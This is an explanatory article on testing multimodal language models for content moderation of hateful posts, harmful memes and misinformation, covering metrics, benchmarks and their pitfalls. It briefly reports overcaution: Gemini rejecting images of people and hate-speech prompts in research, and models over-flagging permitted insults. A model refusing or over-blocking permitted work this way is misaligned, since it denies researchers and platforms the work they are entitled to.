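# Evaluating multimodal language models on misinformation, hate speech and memes

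## What is being tested, and the measures used

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes text and images, and sometimes video or audio, and answers in text. In content moderation, a platform checks posts against its rules and decides whether to remove, label, demote or leave them. Because many posts combine pictures with words, researchers have been testing whether MLLMs can do the checking, mainly on hateful posts, harmful memes and misinformation. In the basic test, a researcher gives the model a post, asks whether it breaks a rule, and compares the answer with the reference label, which is the answer the test counts as correct.

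This matters in practice now because Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, already uses large language models for much of its review work. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the models handle 50% of the requests that used to go to people, and that Meta is aiming for 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

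### Three kinds of content

A hateful post attacks or demeans people because of an attribute such as race, religion, disability or gender. Its image and text may each be harmless alone but hateful together. For example, a photograph of wheelchair users at a bus stop with the words "And this is why nothing runs on time" blames disabled people for late buses.

A meme is an image, usually with text on it, that people copy and alter online. Some harmful memes are hateful, but a meme can also do harm without attacking anyone. For example, a picture of a railway track at sunset and the phrase "Best selfie spot in town" are each harmless, but printing the phrase on the picture encourages people to stand on the rails.

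Multimodal misinformation misleads through the pairing of text and image. Suppose it rained hard in a town called Millbrook this morning, and somebody posts "Heavy rain in Millbrook today" above a ten-year-old photograph of a flooded high street in another country. The caption is true and the photograph is genuine, but the reader believes that Millbrook is under water. Researchers call this an out-of-context image. It differs from the other two examples in a way that matters for testing, because even close attention to the post won't reveal where the photograph came from.

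### The older approach

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the social network Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. They divide a platform's policy into what it forbids (a list of labels with short descriptions), why it does so (the principles), and how to apply it (the scope of each label and the exceptions).

Nobody can apply 26,000 words by hand to every post, so platforms have long given part of the work to classifiers. A classifier is a fairly small model that has learned one task from labelled examples and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. Majumdar and colleagues describe how Bluesky uses one. The platform sends each posted image to a commercial service called Hive, whose classifier returns 128 scores for categories such as nudity, gore, drugs and hate imagery. Bluesky's own software then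 applies fixed thresholds. It labels an image "self-harm" if the self-harm score is at least 0.96, and "porn" if the sexual-activity score is at least 0.90. An image with a self-harm score of 0.95 gets no self-harm label. The software also misses any harm for which it checks no score, including the harm in the bus-stop post, whose photograph is harmless by itself. Bluesky leaves intolerance, threats and rudeness to human moderators.

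Other classifiers take text, or text and image together, and can be very accurate with enough labelled data. But *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) points out that every new policy, or even a shift in the mix of labels, requires retraining the whole pipeline.

### How an MLLM turns a post into a label

Most openly published MLLMs have the three parts described in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025): a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder converts the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent its content. The projector maps those vectors into the vector space the language model uses for words. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens, and the language model processes them much as it processes words. In the notation of *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), N visual tokens and K text tokens form one sequence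 of length N + K. The model generates its answer from this sequence, one token at a time.

It follows that words printed on a meme usually arrive as part of the picture, and the encoder has to capture them well enough for the language model to recover them. The projector is a second narrow point. *MS-Resampler* (2026) notes that it determines what visual information reaches the language model and how many tokens that information may occupy. If a small caption or a badge on a uniform gets lost there, no amount of later reasoning brings it back. (The makers of closed commercial models publish little about their internals, so for those models this outline is a presumption.)

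The model replies in text, which has to be converted to a label before it can be scored. One method is to ask for the answer in a fixed form. Majumdar and colleagues' prompt lists eleven codes, from S0 for "no moderation" to S10 for "other unsafe", and a short program can pick the code out of the reply. This fails when the model writes something else. *MM-Soc* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of MLLMs on social media tasks, therefore reports a "success rate", the share of replies in the requested format. On one set of news articles, most of the models scored above 90%, but one small model scored 21%, so few of its replies could be graded.

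The other method skips the written reply and takes the model's probabilities. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small MLLM that its developers trained for moderation in this way. The operator puts the policy as a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the software takes the model's raw scores for the two possible next words, z_yes and z_no. It turns them into one number:

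s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

With raw scores of 1.2 and 0.2, for example, s is 0.73. Anything over 0.5 counts as a yes. Unlike a bare label, a graded score lets the operator move the cut-off, such as by flagging only scores of 0.9 or higher if wrongful removals are the greater worry.

A model that gives graded scores may still misjudge posts whose parts are harmless separately. *Shieldstral* built its training questions about images with text by counting the combination as unsafe if either part was unsafe. That rule would count the bus-stop post as safe, because its image and text are each harmless.

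### What an MLLM offers instead

MLLMs are attractive mainly because a moderator can give one a written policy and change it the next day without training anything. Testers call this zero-shot use, meaning that the model gets instructions of any length but no labelled examples. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the label descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged.

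In few-shot use, the prompt contains some labelled examples, either alongside the detailed rules or in place of them. Majumdar and colleagues supplied ten posts for each label plus ten safe ones, and the extra images slowed one open model, Gemma 4, from about 49 posts a minute to about 10.

A fine-tuned model, by contrast, has had further training on labelled examples of the task it is tested on. Nearly all the older classifiers are fine-tuned, but an MLLM can be too, so a test of an MLLM is not necessarily zero-shot.

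MLLMs can also give reasons for their decisions. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists better explanations to users as a potential benefit but warns that these models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Some systems make the reasons optional to save time. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) returns only a label by default and, on request, briefly explains how the supplied policy applies.

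Such accounts are useful for seeing where two models disagree. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, to cite the rules behind their decisions. Given a crude insult to Christ, Gemma cited the offence to Christians and chose "intolerance", while Qwen cited the language and chose "rude". Whenever the models disagreed, two of the researchers judged which had made the better decision, and they often disagreed with each other. However, a model's stated reason is also just output, and may not be what produced the label.

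### The measures

Take 100 posts, of which 10 are harmful according to the reference labels, and a model that flags 12.

| | Model answers "harmful" | Model answers "harmless" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by reference label | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless by reference label | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (6 + 84) / 100 = 0.90.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 6 / 12 = 0.50. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flags, here 6 / 10 = 0.60. On a platform, low precision means removing harmless posts, and low recall means leaving harmful ones up. A model can usually improve one at the expense of the other by flagging more or fewer posts.

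F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so F1 is low if either one is very low. A model that flagged all 100 posts would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, giving an F1 of 0.18.

The figures so far are for the harmful class. For the harmless class, precision is 84 / 88 = 0.95, recall is 84 / 90 = 0.93 and F1 is 0.94. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, (0.55 + 0.94) / 2, or about 0.74, so the 10 harmful posts count as much as the 90 harmless ones. Some papers report F1 for the harmful class and others report macro-F1. Comparing an F1 from one study with a macro-F1 from another is misleading, because the same model on the same posts has an F1 of 0.55 and a macro-F1 of 0.74.

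AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a random harmful post a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 10 harmful and 90 harmless posts in the table form 10 × 90 = 900 pairs. If the model answers only yes or no, it ranks 6 × 84 = 504 pairs correctly and 4 × 6 = 24 wrongly, and the other 372 are ties. AUROC is then (504 + 186) / 900 = 0.77. Graded scores would break the ties, and AUROC could then be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.97 for the same table. This is because AUROC also measures how well the model orders posts on the same side of the cut-off, which the table doesn't show.

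A rule that always answers "harmless" gets 90 posts right, so its accuracy is 0.90, the same as the model's, even though the model finds six in ten harmful posts and the rule finds none. The rule's recall is therefore zero. Its precision is 0 / 0, which testers conventionally count as zero, so its F1 on the harmful class is also zero. Its F1 on the harmless class is 0.95, which makes its macro-F1 0.47. Every pair of harmful and harmless posts is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Where violations are rarer, the rule's accuracy is even higher.

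Real results sometimes match those of a model that gives every item the same answer. In tests by Jin and colleagues, BLIP-2 (the Flan-T5-XL version) sorted news articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact into true and false with an accuracy of 0.721, well above the 0.5 of random guessing. But its macro-F1 was 0.419 and its AUROC was 0.500. A model that always chose the larger class would get the same scores if that class made up 72% of the items.

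Precision and recall also show differences between systems that F1 alone does not. On 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that the platform's own moderation had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, so everything it flagged was a violation, but it missed about seven violations in eight. Google's Gemini 3.5, zero-shot with the full policy, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. Its F1 was 0.60 against Bluesky's 0.22, but nearly half of what it flagged was harmless, and a platform mainly concerned with avoiding wrongful removals might prefer Bluesky's system despite its lower F1. With labelled examples in place of the detailed policy, Gemini's F1 was 0.59. The difference from 0.60 is not meaningful, since only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations and a single post changes recall by almost four points. The gap between Gemini and Bluesky's system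 is much too large to explain that way.

Fine-tuned models can outperform all of these methods on the task they were trained for. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small text-only model, on the PolitiFact articles and got a macro-F1 of 0.952, against 0.749 for the best zero-shot MLLM. The MLLMs in that comparison are several generations old, so the size of the gap is out of date. Fine-tuning can also hurt performance when a model has to apply different rules from the ones it was trained on. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4, which Meta fine-tuned on its own list of safety categories, reached an F1 of only 0.24 on the random Bluesky posts, while the general-purpose Llama 4 model reached 0.44.

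## Defining the harm and choosing the task

Before choosing posts or models, an evaluator must decide what question the model will answer. Suppose a meme shows a photograph of a female government minister with the words "Back to the kitchen, you idiot". The evaluator could ask the model whether the meme is hateful, which rules it breaks, whom it attacks, or whether a particular platform should remove it. A model may answer one of these questions correctly and another incorrectly.

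### Task formats

The simplest format is a yes/no question. Jin and colleagues gave their models a meme and asked, "Is the following meme hateful?" The answers are easy to score and resemble a moderator's choice to remove a post or leave it up. But a model that labels the minister meme hateful only because it contains the word "idiot" scores the same as one that detects the sexism.

A bare yes/no question also doesn't specify what the tester means by "hateful". In an example from *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o described a meme well but, under a simple prompt, failed to flag it as hateful. The researchers responded with a longer prompt that defines hate and explains how to weigh the image and text together. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, also includes definitions in its yes/no prompt to separate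 identity-based hate from general offensiveness.

A second format asks for one category from a list, such as the eleven codes that Majumdar and colleagues took from Bluesky's policy. The answer shows which rule a post breaks according to the model, but some wrong categories matter more than others. Majumdar and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 often chose "porn" where Gemma 4 chose "sexual", and "safe" where Gemma chose "rude". Only the second disagreement changes whether the platform acts at all, and it was also harder to settle. The two human judges preferred Gemma's choice in 89% of the splits between "sexual" and "porn", but they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of the splits between "rude" and "safe".

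The minister meme is both an insult and sexist, so a tester who allows only one category has to mark one correct answer as wrong. *AHA-Memes* instead asks for every category that applies, from a list of ten. Scoring then has to allow for partly correct answers, because an answer of only "insult" leads to the right decision about removal but identifies just one of the two violations.

Some tests require the model to identify whom a post attacks. The target matters because hate speech rules usually protect particular groups. Calling a minister an idiot insults one person, while telling her to go back to the kitchen attacks women as a group. Identifying the group isn't enough to show that a post is hateful, though, since a meme that condemns sexism is also about women.

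Testers can also ask models to explain their answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), four models labeled memes as hateful or not and justified each label, given either no examples or three. Justifications can expose a right answer reached for a bad reason, but somebody has to grade them. It is also easy to read too much into them. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models for supporting excerpts from Bluesky's policy, Gemma never cited 50% of the policy's 177 rules and Qwen never cited 47%. The models may have missed those rules, or the rules may not have applied to the posts in the sample.

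Finally, a tester can supply a policy and ask the model to apply it. This format is the closest to a moderator's job, and it makes the tester write down what counts as a violation, which the other formats often leave vague.

### Hateful, offensive, harmful and uncivil

Researchers use several terms for bad content, with different meanings. Hateful content attacks people for an attribute such as race. Offensive content insults or upsets people, whether or not it attacks them for such an attribute. Harmful content also includes material that insults nobody, such as a railway-track selfie meme. Uncivil content is rude in tone. "You idiot" is uncivil but not hateful, while "Women are better suited to the home than to government" demeans women in a polite tone.

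The most widely used test set for memes, Hateful Memes (2020), labels each meme only as hateful or not. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 of these memes on two scales, incivility and intolerance. They define incivility as a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, and intolerance as content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, calls for segregation, violent speech, and stereotypes used to disqualify a group. Three annotators labelled every meme, and the majority decided the final label.

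| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

Rudeness and intolerance usually occur together, so a model that detects only rudeness can score fairly well as a detector of intolerance. If it detected rudeness perfectly, it would flag 44% of these memes, with a precision of 0.70 (31/44) and a recall of 0.84 (31/37) for intolerance. However, it would wrongly flag every rude but tolerant meme and miss every politely worded intolerant one.

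Herrmann and colleagues then found that the original "hateful" label matched their intolerance label on 89% of memes and their incivility label on 80%, so it tracks content more closely than tone. Scoring a model against the original labels would therefore count 11% of its answers as mistakes even if it identified intolerance perfectly.

The match also varies by type of abuse. Of the memes that the new annotators marked as racist, sexist or intolerant of a religion, more than 90% were originally labelled hateful. For political intolerance, such as denying the legitimacy of opponents, the figure is 35%. That is the same as the rate for the whole sample, so political intolerance doesn't help predict a meme's original label. Only 63 memes were politically intolerant, but the contrast is large. A good score on Hateful Memes is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect political intolerance.

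The study tested GPT-5.1, a closed OpenAI model, and two open models with about seven billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6. The table gives accuracy on each of the three questions. "Own labels" means the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same labelling scheme they tested it on, and "all labels" means they fine-tuned it on both schemes.

| Model | Training | Hateful | Uncivil | Intolerant |
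|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | None (zero-shot) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None (zero-shot) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Own labels | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | All labels | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | None (zero-shot) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Own labels | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | All labels | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

LLaVA's zero-shot accuracy falls from 0.68 for hatefulness to 0.49 for intolerance, although the two labels agree on nearly nine memes in ten. The small models seem to capture the meaning of "hateful" adequately but that of "intolerant" much less well. GPT-5.1 performed about equally well on both.

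Herrmann and colleagues focus mainly on the kinds of mistakes the models made. After training on the hateful label, LLaVA missed 75% of hateful memes and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. After training on the finer labels, it missed 52% of intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. Qwen's miss rate fell from 58% to 36%, while its false alarm rate rose from 4% to 9%. They conclude that finer labels make models less likely to overlook harmful content. That may be right, but each comparison changes both the training labels and the test question, so it can't separate their effects.

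Accuracy on the original hateful label is cleaner evidence, because the test stays the same. Adding the finer labels to training raised Qwen's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.82 and LLaVA's from 0.73 to 0.76. Replacing the hateful label with the finer ones did not help, giving 0.75 for Qwen and 0.73 for LLaVA. So the finer labels seem to add information, at least for these small models, but they don't make the original label redundant.

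Whether a platform should act on incivility is a policy choice. Bluesky has a "rude" label, so some of the 13% of memes that are uncivil but tolerant could violate its rules, but a model fine-tuned on Hateful Memes has mostly learned not to flag such memes.

### Several violations at once, and rules that change

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 language models on two of the harder formats. The benchmark tests whether a model can identify every violation in a post and follow whatever rules currently apply, as any moderator must. It contains only English text, so it doesn't test whether a model can read a meme.

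For the first task, models had to assign any of twelve labels to each of 1,400 texts. Of these, 980 contained violations, and 81% of those had at least two. The number of violations per text is partly artificial, since the researchers used a language model, Grok-3, to merge short related texts into longer ones.

Dong and colleagues report three scores for this task. Micro-F1 pools all the label decisions before calculating F1, so common labels dominate it. Macro-F1 gives "drug abuse" (34 texts) as much weight as "insult" (575 texts). Coverage is the share of correct labels that the model found for each violating text, averaged across those texts. The last column of the table is for the second task, described below.

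| Model (zero-shot) | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Coverage | F1 with changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Every model scores far higher on micro-F1 than on macro-F1, which means it handles common violations much better than rare ones. A platform that looked only at the micro-F1 of 0.83 could easily miss a serious weakness on, say, abuse of disabled people.

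The reference labels should be treated with some caution, because a committee of three models (DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o) produced them, and human experts stepped in only when all three disagreed. Two of these models are near the top of the table, and they may have benefited from being scored against labels they helped produce. But GLM-4.5 did equally well without being on the committee, so this can't fully explain their high scores.

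The second task used 2,000 texts and four sets of rules, one each for news livestream comments, an esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. Anything the rules did not forbid was allowed. The shopping site forbade all insults, while the esports chat forbade insults about gender but permitted ordinary trash talk, so "You idiot" broke only the shopping site's rules. The minister meme's caption would break the rules of both.

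The models in the table reached an average F1 of only 0.54 to 0.61 across the four sets. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average for six models by 0.03. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suspect that safety training leads models to flag offensive-sounding words even where the rules permit them.

The lower share of violations in the esports chat can explain at least part of that drop. General insults appear in 591 of the 2,000 texts, and they violate the shopping rules but not the esports rules. Precision falls when violations become rarer, even if the model is just as good at telling violations from acceptable texts. For example, a model that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable texts has a precision of 0.73 if 40% of the texts are violations and 0.50 if 20% are. Measuring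 how often the model flags texts that contain only permitted insults would be a better test of the suspicion.

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the task of applying a policy to posts with images into steps. A model has to identify which rules a post triggers, work out how those rules interact (an exception for news reporting may override a ban on gore, for instance), and judge whether it has enough information to decide. If it doesn't, it receives the missing context and then decides. The 2,166 cases cover nudity, dangerous behaviour and gore, not hate or misinformation, but the steps would be much the same for those.

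In 1,248 of the cases, the correct response is that the post alone doesn't provide enough information to judge it. A photograph of a wound, for example, might be acceptable in medical teaching but forbidden in a children's feed. An ordinary yes/no test doesn't let a model answer that it needs more context, so it rewards guessing.

| Step | Measure | Best of ten models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
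| Identify the rules triggered | Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Work out how rules interact | Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Judge whether the information suffices | Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Decide once given the context | Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Decide correctly in every context for the same post | Accuracy | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The last row matters most for moderation. Models often reached the right decision in one context and the wrong one in another, which suggests that many of their correct decisions did not come from applying the rule to the context. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, now have successors, so the measured gap may be out of date. Larger models were not always better, since Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the smallest, was the best at recognising missing information. Giving the models rules already broken into parts improved their scores by at most 0.055.

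A model trained to accept any policy won't necessarily apply one well. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Shieldstral, it flagged 34% of the random posts, although fewer than 3% were violations. Mistral, the general-purpose model that Shieldstral is derived from, flagged 10%.

### MM-Soc taken apart

The MM-Soc benchmark, which Jin and colleagues published in 2024, combined five existing and new datasets into ten tasks. Seven were classification tasks covering misinformation, hate, humour, sarcasm, offensiveness, sentiment, and topic tags for YouTube videos. The other three were reading the text in an image, describing the image, and describing its social context, including which groups it targeted.

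The researchers tested ten open models from four families: two versions of LLaVA-1.5, four of InstructBLIP, three of BLIP-2, and LLaMA-Adapter-v2. They left closed models out of the main comparison, partly because Gemini rejected images of people and prompts about hate speech.

For six of the classification tasks, they also reported the score of random guessing. This baseline is useful because a random guesser's macro-F1 is below 0.5 when two classes differ in size. For a class that makes up a share p of the items, a coin flip has precision p and recall 0.5, so the F1 is p / (p + 0.5). With classes of 19% and 81%, the two F1 scores are 0.28 and 0.62, and macro-F1 is 0.45.

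| Task | Best macro-F1 | Best model | Random guessing | Models above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.642 | LLaVA-13B | 0.459 | 5 of 10 |
| Hateful memes | 0.587 | BLIP-2 (Flan-T5-XXL) | 0.500 | 5 of 10 |
| Humour | 0.556 | LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 0.467 | 2 of 10 |
| Sarcasm | 0.512 | BLIP-2 (Flan-T5-XXL) | 0.460 | 3 of 10 |
| Offensiveness | 0.484 | LLaVA-7B | 0.493 | 0 of 10 |
| Sentiment (three classes) | 0.335 | InstructBLIP (Flan-T5-XXL) | 0.286 | 4 of 10 |

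No model beat random guessing on offensiveness, and three had the same accuracy (0.393) and macro-F1 (0.282). These three almost certainly called every meme offensive or every meme inoffensive, because their scores, like BLIP-2's on PolitiFact, match those of a model that always gives the same answer. If that answer is right for a share a of the items, F1 is 2a / (1 + a) for that class and zero for the other, so macro-F1 is a / (1 + a), which is 0.282 when a = 0.393.

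The models' errors may partly reflect how the task was set up. The prompt was "Is the following meme offensive?", with no definition of "offensive", and the reference labels came from crowd workers. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels reflect the views of a hypothetical "average Twitter user". A model with a different but reasonable idea of offence would also lose marks, and the score doesn't show whether a model disagreed with the labels or misunderstood the meme.

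The misinformation results show how much the choice of measure matters. They come from GossipCop, a set of 12,840 entertainment news articles labelled real or fake. The random-guessing score implies that about 81% of the test articles belonged to one class, and the "always the larger class" row is calculated from that share.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.812 | 0.499 | 0.524 |
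| LLaVA-13B | 0.773 | 0.534 | 0.535 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 0.673 | 0.556 | 0.581 |
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 0.448 | 0.500 |
| Always the larger class | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa-large (fine-tuned, text only) | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.820 |

Choosing a model by accuracy can favour one that misses most of the smaller class. LLaVA-7B beats both LLaVA-13B and LLaMA-Adapter-v2 on accuracy, but the order reverses on macro-F1. LLaVA-7B's accuracy of 0.812 is about what it would have got by always choosing the larger class. It seems to have recognised roughly one in twenty articles from the smaller class, an estimate derived from its three scores.

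The fine-tuned models in the comparison read only the text of the articles. On GossipCop, the best of them reached a macro-F1 of 0.820, against 0.556 for the best MLLM. On PolitiFact, DeBERTa scored 0.952 and LLaVA-13B 0.749, but the test set was small. The accuracies are consistent with about 104 articles, of which DeBERTa classified 100 correctly and LLaVA-13B 86, so the gap is real but the scores are not precise to three decimal places.

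DeBERTa scored 0.952 using only the text, so the articles can be sorted without looking at the pictures, and the task is a poor test of combining text and image. The model had no sources to check facts against, so it must have picked up features of wording or topic that differ between the real and fake articles in the set. These features may not carry over to later news. Other kinds of misinformation, such as a genuine photograph with a false date, need quite different tests.

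Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the two LLaVA models on all the tasks together. Training on the correct answers alone improved performance on misinformation, offensiveness and sentiment but reduced it on hate, humour and sarcasm. When they added explanations written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, hate detection improved by 18%. The same training can therefore improve performance on one harm and reduce it on another, which is a good reason to test harms separately.

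The individual tasks deserve more attention than the overall ranking. LLaVA-13B came first with an average of 0.402, but that average mixes macro-F1 with ROUGE-L, which here measures how many words a description shares, in order, with one written by GPT-4V. LLaVA-13B's image descriptions averaged 71 words and scored 0.259, while those of the largest BLIP-2 averaged 10 words and scored 0.133. BLIP-2 was better at detecting hateful memes but ranked lower overall, partly because it wrote short captions.

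### Broader suites

Later suites added more tasks drawn from social networks. *SNS-Bench-VL* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 25 models on 4,001 questions collected from the Chinese platform REDnote. Its eight tasks include reading text in images and answering questions about posts, as in earlier suites. They also include choosing hashtags and replies, matching posts to searches, writing search queries, sorting posts by topic, and judging whether a post would appeal to men, women or both.

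Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average score, 80.3%, followed by the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B with 80.0%. Another open model, QVQ-72B, averaged 79.3%, but its scores on individual tasks were very different from theirs. It got 98% on choosing a single hashtag and 24% on reading text in images, a skill that anyone moderating memes would need.

None of the eight tasks is about harm, and Guo and colleagues removed offensive and politically sensitive posts while building the dataset. A high score shows that a model can follow ordinary posts about food, fashion and travel. That ability is probably necessary for moderation, but the test leaves out the posts that moderators worry about.

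## Testing on hateful posts and memes

A model can often guess that a post is hateful from a single word. To test whether it can interpret a picture and its text together, researchers need posts on which such guesses fail. The best-known test set, Hateful Memes, consists largely of such posts.

### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and pictures that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators then cut the set to about 46,000 by removing memes that were not in English, memes that broke other rules (such as those on nudity or calls to violence), and memes containing slurs, because a slur reveals that a meme is hateful even without the picture.

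To avoid copyright problems, the annotators looked for a Getty Images stock photograph that would preserve each meme's meaning. If they found one, they printed the original words on it, and if not, they dropped the meme. The 10,000 memes in the finished set are therefore synthetic. Much of their wording comes from real memes, but nobody posted these versions.

Other annotators then rated each new meme for hatefulness. A meme is hateful if it attacks people for a characteristic such as race. Violent or dehumanising speech, claims of inferiority, calls for exclusion and mockery of hate crimes count as attacks. Annotators need knowledge of the world to apply some exceptions. Attacking a terrorist group is not hateful, and insulting a celebrity is hateful only if the insult concerns such a characteristic.

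In the last step, the annotators tried to make benign confounders for each hateful meme, which are harmless near-copies with only the image or only the text changed. Kiela and colleagues illustrate this with a meme that is mean but not hateful, showing a skunk with the words "love the way you smell today". Replacing the skunk with roses turns the insult into a compliment. Changing the words instead produces a plain remark about skunks.

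| Picture | Words | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | "Love the way you smell today" | Mean |
| Roses | "Love the way you smell today" | Harmless |
| Skunk | "Skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless |

A model given only the words has to give the same answer for the first two memes, so it gets one of them wrong. A model given only the pictures likewise gets one of the two skunk memes wrong, so a model needs both the words and the pictures to get all three right.

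The test set has 1,000 memes, half of them hateful. In 400 of the hateful memes, the hate depends on the combination of text and image, and in the other 100 the text or the image is hateful by itself. The harmless half consists of 200 copies of hateful memes with the text changed, 200 copies with the image changed, and 100 unrelated memes. If the hateful original of every changed-image copy is also in the test set, a text-only model must get at least 200 memes wrong, because each copy has the same text as its original but the opposite label. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.80.

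The first models fell far short of that limit. After fine-tuning, the text-only model BERT had an accuracy of 0.628, and the better of two image-only models had 0.527. A version of Visual BERT, the best model that used both text and images, reached 0.695, with an AUROC of 0.754. A separate group of trained annotators averaged an accuracy of 0.847. The model scores are now out of date, but they show that the models of 2020 gained little from the pictures, about seven points of accuracy over text alone.

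Facebook then ran a competition with $100,000 in prizes and more than 3,300 participants. According to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020), the best entry had an AUROC of 0.845 on a new test set. That set had 2,000 memes, and *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that the set's makers included confounders chosen because VisualBERT got them wrong. The winning score is not directly comparable to the annotators' 0.847, which is an accuracy on different memes.

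The winning entry, *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* (Zhu, 2020), combined the outputs of four fine-tuned models. Zhu reasoned that many memes depend on knowledge that a few thousand training examples can't supply, so some of the models received labels describing each picture as extra words. A Google service identified the people, events and objects in the picture, and another program guessed the race and gender of each face.

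Zhu also found that a model could classify all three versions of the skunk meme correctly by detecting a mismatch between words and picture, without understanding the insult. The words fit the picture in an ordinary way in both harmless versions, but not in the mean one. One of Zhu's four models had already learned to judge whether a caption fits a picture. Zhu kept that part of the model, relabelled "fits" as harmless and "doesn't fit" as hateful, and continued training. AUROC on the development memes was 0.778, against 0.765 when that part started from random values. This small gain could be chance, but the model also did well from the start of training, which suggests that mismatch and hatefulness are correlated in this set.

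Hateful Memes is still a good test of whether a model combines image and text, but it is a poor sample of the memes people post on platforms. Its makers removed slurs, replaced the pictures with clean stock photographs, and made half the test memes hateful.

### Sets collected from real posts

*Exploring Hate Speech Detection in Multimodal Publications* (Gomez, Gibert and colleagues, 2019) introduced MMHS150K, a set of 150,000 tweets with pictures, each containing at least one of 51 terms common in hate speech. The task is to separate attacks from other uses of the same words, such as members of a minority using a slur among themselves. Three crowd workers labelled each tweet, and the majority vote was hateful for about a quarter of them. Some workers judged tweets by the slurs alone, even though they had been given the definition of hate speech. None of the study's models that combined text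 and images beat the text-only ones.

*Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) covers harmful memes, including ones that are not hateful. The researchers collected memes about COVID-19 for their HarMeme dataset, mostly through Google Images searches such as "Wuhan Virus Memes" and "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes". Annotators labelled each meme very harmful, partially harmful or harmless, and most later studies merge the two harmful classes. One meme in the dataset likens American news channels to China's censored media. The researchers count it as harmful to the channels, although it is neither hateful nor offensive.

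Searching by topic left a bias in the set. Many of the memes show Donald Trump, and most of those are harmful according to the annotators. When Pramanick and colleagues examined which parts of a meme influenced their best model, they found that Trump's face had led it to call a harmless meme very harmful. (Results on this set also appear under the name Harm-C, which *MOMENTA* (2021) gave it when adding a companion set on US politics, Harm-P.)

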